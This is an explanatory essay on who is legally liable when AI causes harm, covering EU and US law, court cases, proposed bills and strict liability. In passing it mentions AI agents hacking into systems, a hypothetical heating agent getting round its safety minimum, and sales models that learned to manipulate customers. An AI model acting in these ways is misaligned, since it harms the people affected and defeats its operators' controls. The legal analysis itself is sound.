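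Since an effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act does refer to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which seems to require intent. In its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission largely removes this difficulty by accepting that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or rewards without anyone planning it. The sales models that El and Zou trained to win over customers could therefore fall under the ban if they deceived people seriously enough. But the guidelines do not bind judges, who may read "purposefully" more strictly.

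The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers some unfair deals. A lender would probably break it by using AI to find people in financial trouble and press ruinous loans on them. The ban is harder to apply to rent-setting software. A tenant who pays too much because every flat in town is expensive has still made an informed decision, so any remedy she has is under antitrust law.

Propaganda mostly falls outside Article 5 too. A chatbot that flatters a foreign government may change what its users believe, but a regulator would have to identify a decision it distorted and a significant harm that followed. That might be possible if a chatbot persuaded patients to refuse treatment, but it is much less likely if it led a student to hand in a slanted essay.

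For persecution, the most relevant part of Article 5 is its ban on social scoring. It covers AI that rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. In one example from the guidelines, which resembles the Dutch affair, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The ban applies even if nobody at the agency dislikes foreigners. Any fine goes to the state, and Article 5 itself gives the family no compensation.

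### Which losses a defective product covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges must consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale.

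Claimants also get help proving a defect. If a manufacturer defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. So a child knocked over by Matthias's galloping robot pet could claim without finding the engineer who made a mistake. The manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has abolished that defence.

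The directive covers only these losses:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, except the product itself and things that people use only for work,
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

The directive's preamble says that discrimination, breaches of privacy and "pure economic loss" do not by themselves trigger liability. Pure economic loss is loss that doesn't follow from injury or damage to property, such as a false debt or an inflated rent. A welfare recipient therefore could not use the directive to recover money that a Robodebt-like program had wrongly taken from her. She might have a claim if the debt demand caused diagnosed depression, but only if the court accepted that a debt calculator can be unsafe in the directive's sense.

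The new directive does not cover propaganda either, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would cite this case, and the reader would answer that the software was defective. Courts have not settled that question, and neither argument would help someone whose only loss was coming to believe something false.

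In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of the gap. It would have let people bring fault-based claims for other kinds of loss, such as missing out on a job because a program discriminated against them. If a company had broken a duty of care and this had probably influenced the program's output, judges would have presumed that the breach caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of such losses must rely on other EU rules, such as those on discrimination and privacy, and on national law.

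### Discrimination without a discriminator

American law has dealt with unintended discrimination for longer. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina used to let Black employees work only in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when a federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began to require new recruits for any other department to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high-school education. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. The Court held that the law concerned the consequences of a hiring practice and not simply the motive.

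Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the job discrimination statute in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice excludes one group disproportionately. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign. If a program passes 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 120 of 1,000 Black applicants, the rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the ratio is 0.6. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicant wins by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that would have served it equally well.

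Software is well suited to this test because an employer can run it on thousands of old applications and count the results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company that supplied the software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

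Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but allowed his disparate-impact claims to go ahead. She accepted that if employers had handed screening over to Workday's software, Workday could be liable as their agent, which means that a supplier can't always leave the legal risk with its customers. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and neither ruling decided whether they do.

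Intent still affects what a victim receives. Someone who proves intentional race discrimination at work can get damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages. Someone who proves disparate impact can get back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not those damages.

The federal government has meanwhile stopped enforcing much of this law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop relying on disparate impact. The agency that handles job discrimination complaints planned to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money. Workers can still sue on their own, because only Congress can change the statute, but they must find a lawyer and pay for the statistical analysis.

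The disparate-impact doctrine would have done little for an American family in the position of the Dutch parents. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only purposeful discrimination. In 2001 it ruled that private individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes. EU law is stronger because it forbids indirect racial discrimination in social benefits as well as in employment, regardless of intent.

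### "The AI did it" as a defence

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could pay full price for a flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

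California has since barred that kind of argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law creates no new right to sue. It would stop a developer from blaming its AI agent for deleting a company's records, but the company would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. In cases of discrimination, overcharging or propaganda, AB 316 helps plaintiffs only if another law already makes the conduct unlawful.

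The security expert Bruce Schneier would apply the same principle everywhere. In an essay reproduced in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he argues that a company should answer for mistakes in an AI system's summaries because it would have to answer for them if human writers had made them. A German court took a similar view in 2026, when it held Google responsible for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. A company whose search engine lists other people's pages can say that the words are theirs, which is also the idea behind Section 230, but a summary is new text that the company's own model has composed.

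German law generally lets the victim of a false statement demand that it stop without proving fault, though claiming damages usually does require proof of fault. Because only a victim can sue, rules of this kind cover propaganda only when it also defames someone. A business can sue if an AI summary wrongly describes it as fraudulent, but no one can sue over a false account of how a war began if it defames nobody.

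### One accident under three rules

Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in a block of flats. A software firm developed it, a letting company deploys it and a caretaker operates it. One freezing weekend the caretaker tells the agent to save gas, and it turns off the heating in one flat. The tenant falls ill and needs treatment that costs €30,000, and a burst pipe ruins €10,000 worth of her furniture. A shop downstairs has to close and loses €5,000 in sales.

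To win in negligence, the tenant must show that somebody left out a reasonable precaution. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a rule that keeps every flat above 12 degrees costs €2 per flat each year. If one flat in 10,000 would otherwise suffer a €40,000 loss each year, the expected loss is €4 per flat, so a careful firm includes the rule. If only one in 100,000 would, the expected loss is 40 cents, so a firm that leaves the rule out is not negligent and an injured tenant bears the loss herself.

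Assume the software firm did include the rule and tested it properly. The table shows who would owe the tenant her €40,000 in three versions of what went wrong.

| | The letting company never set the minimum, though the manual told it to | The agent found a way round the minimum | The caretaker switched the minimum off, despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Letting company | Nobody | Caretaker, or the letting company as his employer |
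| Product liability | Probably nobody | Software firm | Probably nobody |
| Strict liability for developers | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |

Product liability depends on whether the agent was defective. In the first and third versions it worked as the manual described, although the tenant could argue that a safe product would have had a minimum set from the start and made it hard to switch off. In the second version the agent was defective, and the firm's careful testing does not excuse it under the European directive. The tenant might do less well in an American court, because courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident, which is close to a negligence test.

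American courts also used to treat software as information or a service, to which product liability did not apply. That began to change with the case Gervais and Nay use as their main example. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let his mother's product liability claims proceed because they concerned the chatbot's design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

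Under strict liability, the tenant only has to show that the AI agent caused her loss. She always has someone to sue, but the software firm pays even when the caretaker was to blame. The firm could try to recover the money from the letting company, and would probably include a right to do so in its contracts.

The shopkeeper may get no compensation under any of the three kinds of law. The directive does not cover businesses or lost sales, and courts in many countries reject most negligence claims for pure economic loss. A strict liability statute would help the shopkeeper only if it defined harm to include lost income.

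### Four American bills

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would make it easier to sue over AI systems or prosecute the companies behind them. None of the four in the table has passed.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse a system | Lack of reasonable care in design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
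| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, in civil and criminal cases | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Operators: knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm caused by the AI system, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | Unintended actions by a model against third parties |

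The AI LEAD Act has the widest scope. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. It counts financial injury as harm, which the European directive does not, so an overcharged customer might have a claim if she could trace the price to a defect. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the heating example, the court would then dismiss the claims against the letting company unless it had altered or misused the agent.

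Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, responds to the break-ins by AI agents and would amend the hacking law that requires intent. Before Hawley introduced it, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as making firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The version summarised in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) is stricter on developers because it covers harm they "should have known" about, which is a negligence standard. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but prison sentences for negligence alone are rare.

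The same summary suggests a problem with the rule for operators. If an operator must know that the *agent* would act recklessly, judges will have to decide what recklessness means for a program. Anthropic's investigators could not fully settle that question for Mythos 5, even with its complete records. A rule based on the operator's own recklessness would avoid this problem.

The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Third parties are people who, like the tenant, never agreed to use the system. According to Stanciuc, reasonable care would be no defence. The SAFE AI Act also focuses on harm to third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) adds that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it does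 not rely on lawsuits alone.

These bills would matter most for accidents such as Anthropic's four intrusions. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under the CLAIM draft, a company whose records an agent deleted would not have to argue about safeguards. None of the four bills addresses the main difficulty with propaganda, which is that its audience has usually suffered no loss a court can measure.

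### Lawsuits instead of rules

Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. The case for this is serious because a regulator has to decide in advance which precautions to require, and may choose the wrong ones when the technology changes every few months. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look, before release, for dangers no regulator has thought of. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that judges have long adapted old principles of liability to new situations. He thinks state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases.

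But Ohm also saw limits in hacking law, and he urged the senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) likewise finds no clear answer in existing law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) places the most serious gaps in the liability of model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) agrees with the administration that liability can make companies more careful, but thinks Congress or the courts must change the law first.

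The administration's other policies add to the doubt about relying on lawsuits. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, but the order does not address product claims. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", but a victim can't sue over a moral obligation.

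### Arguments about strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil uses old examples to argue for strict liability. If rubble from your neighbour's dynamite hits you or his pet tiger bites off your hand, he must pay even if he took every precaution. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil argues that building the most advanced AI systems is similar.

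Strict liability helps victims because they don't have to reconstruct a developer's decisions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when a few companies hold the evidence. It proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the model.

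Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, the software firm in the heating example owes nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so it has no financial reason to take them into account. Suppose these accidents cause €3 of harm per flat each year and the agent saves €2 of gas. The agent does more harm than good, but a careful firm can keep selling it because tenants bear the €3. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the €3, so it would withdraw the agent or improve it.

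One objection is that developers would pass these payments on to customers or withhold useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that even the AI LEAD Act, much of which requires only reasonable care, would set back American AI and the economy. Higher prices are partly intended, since somebody already pays the €3. But developers don't receive all the benefits they create. If an agent prevents a hundred illnesses and causes one, its developer must pay for the illness it caused and may earn little from those it prevented. Strict liability can then keep a product off the market that would have made people safer.

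Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, worries about innovation and small firms. According to Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, he argues that differing state rules would burden small developers most, and that the norms of the field are too new for courts to apply existing tort law. The second point is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability, because only negligence requires a court to decide what a reasonable developer would do, which it can't do until the field has settled practices. Small developers do face a real burden, since a large company can survive a judgment that would close a start-up, though compulsory insurance would spread the risk.

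Liability of any kind is a weaker deterrent when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that existing tort law does too little to deter such harms. He has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have led to a catastrophe. That would work only if smaller accidents come first and the court can estimate how much worse they might have been.

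Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Once a developer has published one, it can't monitor what users do, fix faults in their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. Under full strict liability, the developer might have to pay for a data theft that a stranger planned with an altered copy, even if it earned nothing from him. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Strict liability could have much the same effect as a ban, even if lawmakers never voted for one.

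An exemption for all open models would let a company avoid liability by publishing a dangerous model instead of selling access to it. The European directive exempts free and open-source software only when people develop or supply it outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. These rules protect volunteers and let an injured customer sue the manufacturer, but they do not help someone harmed by a stranger who downloaded the model himself.
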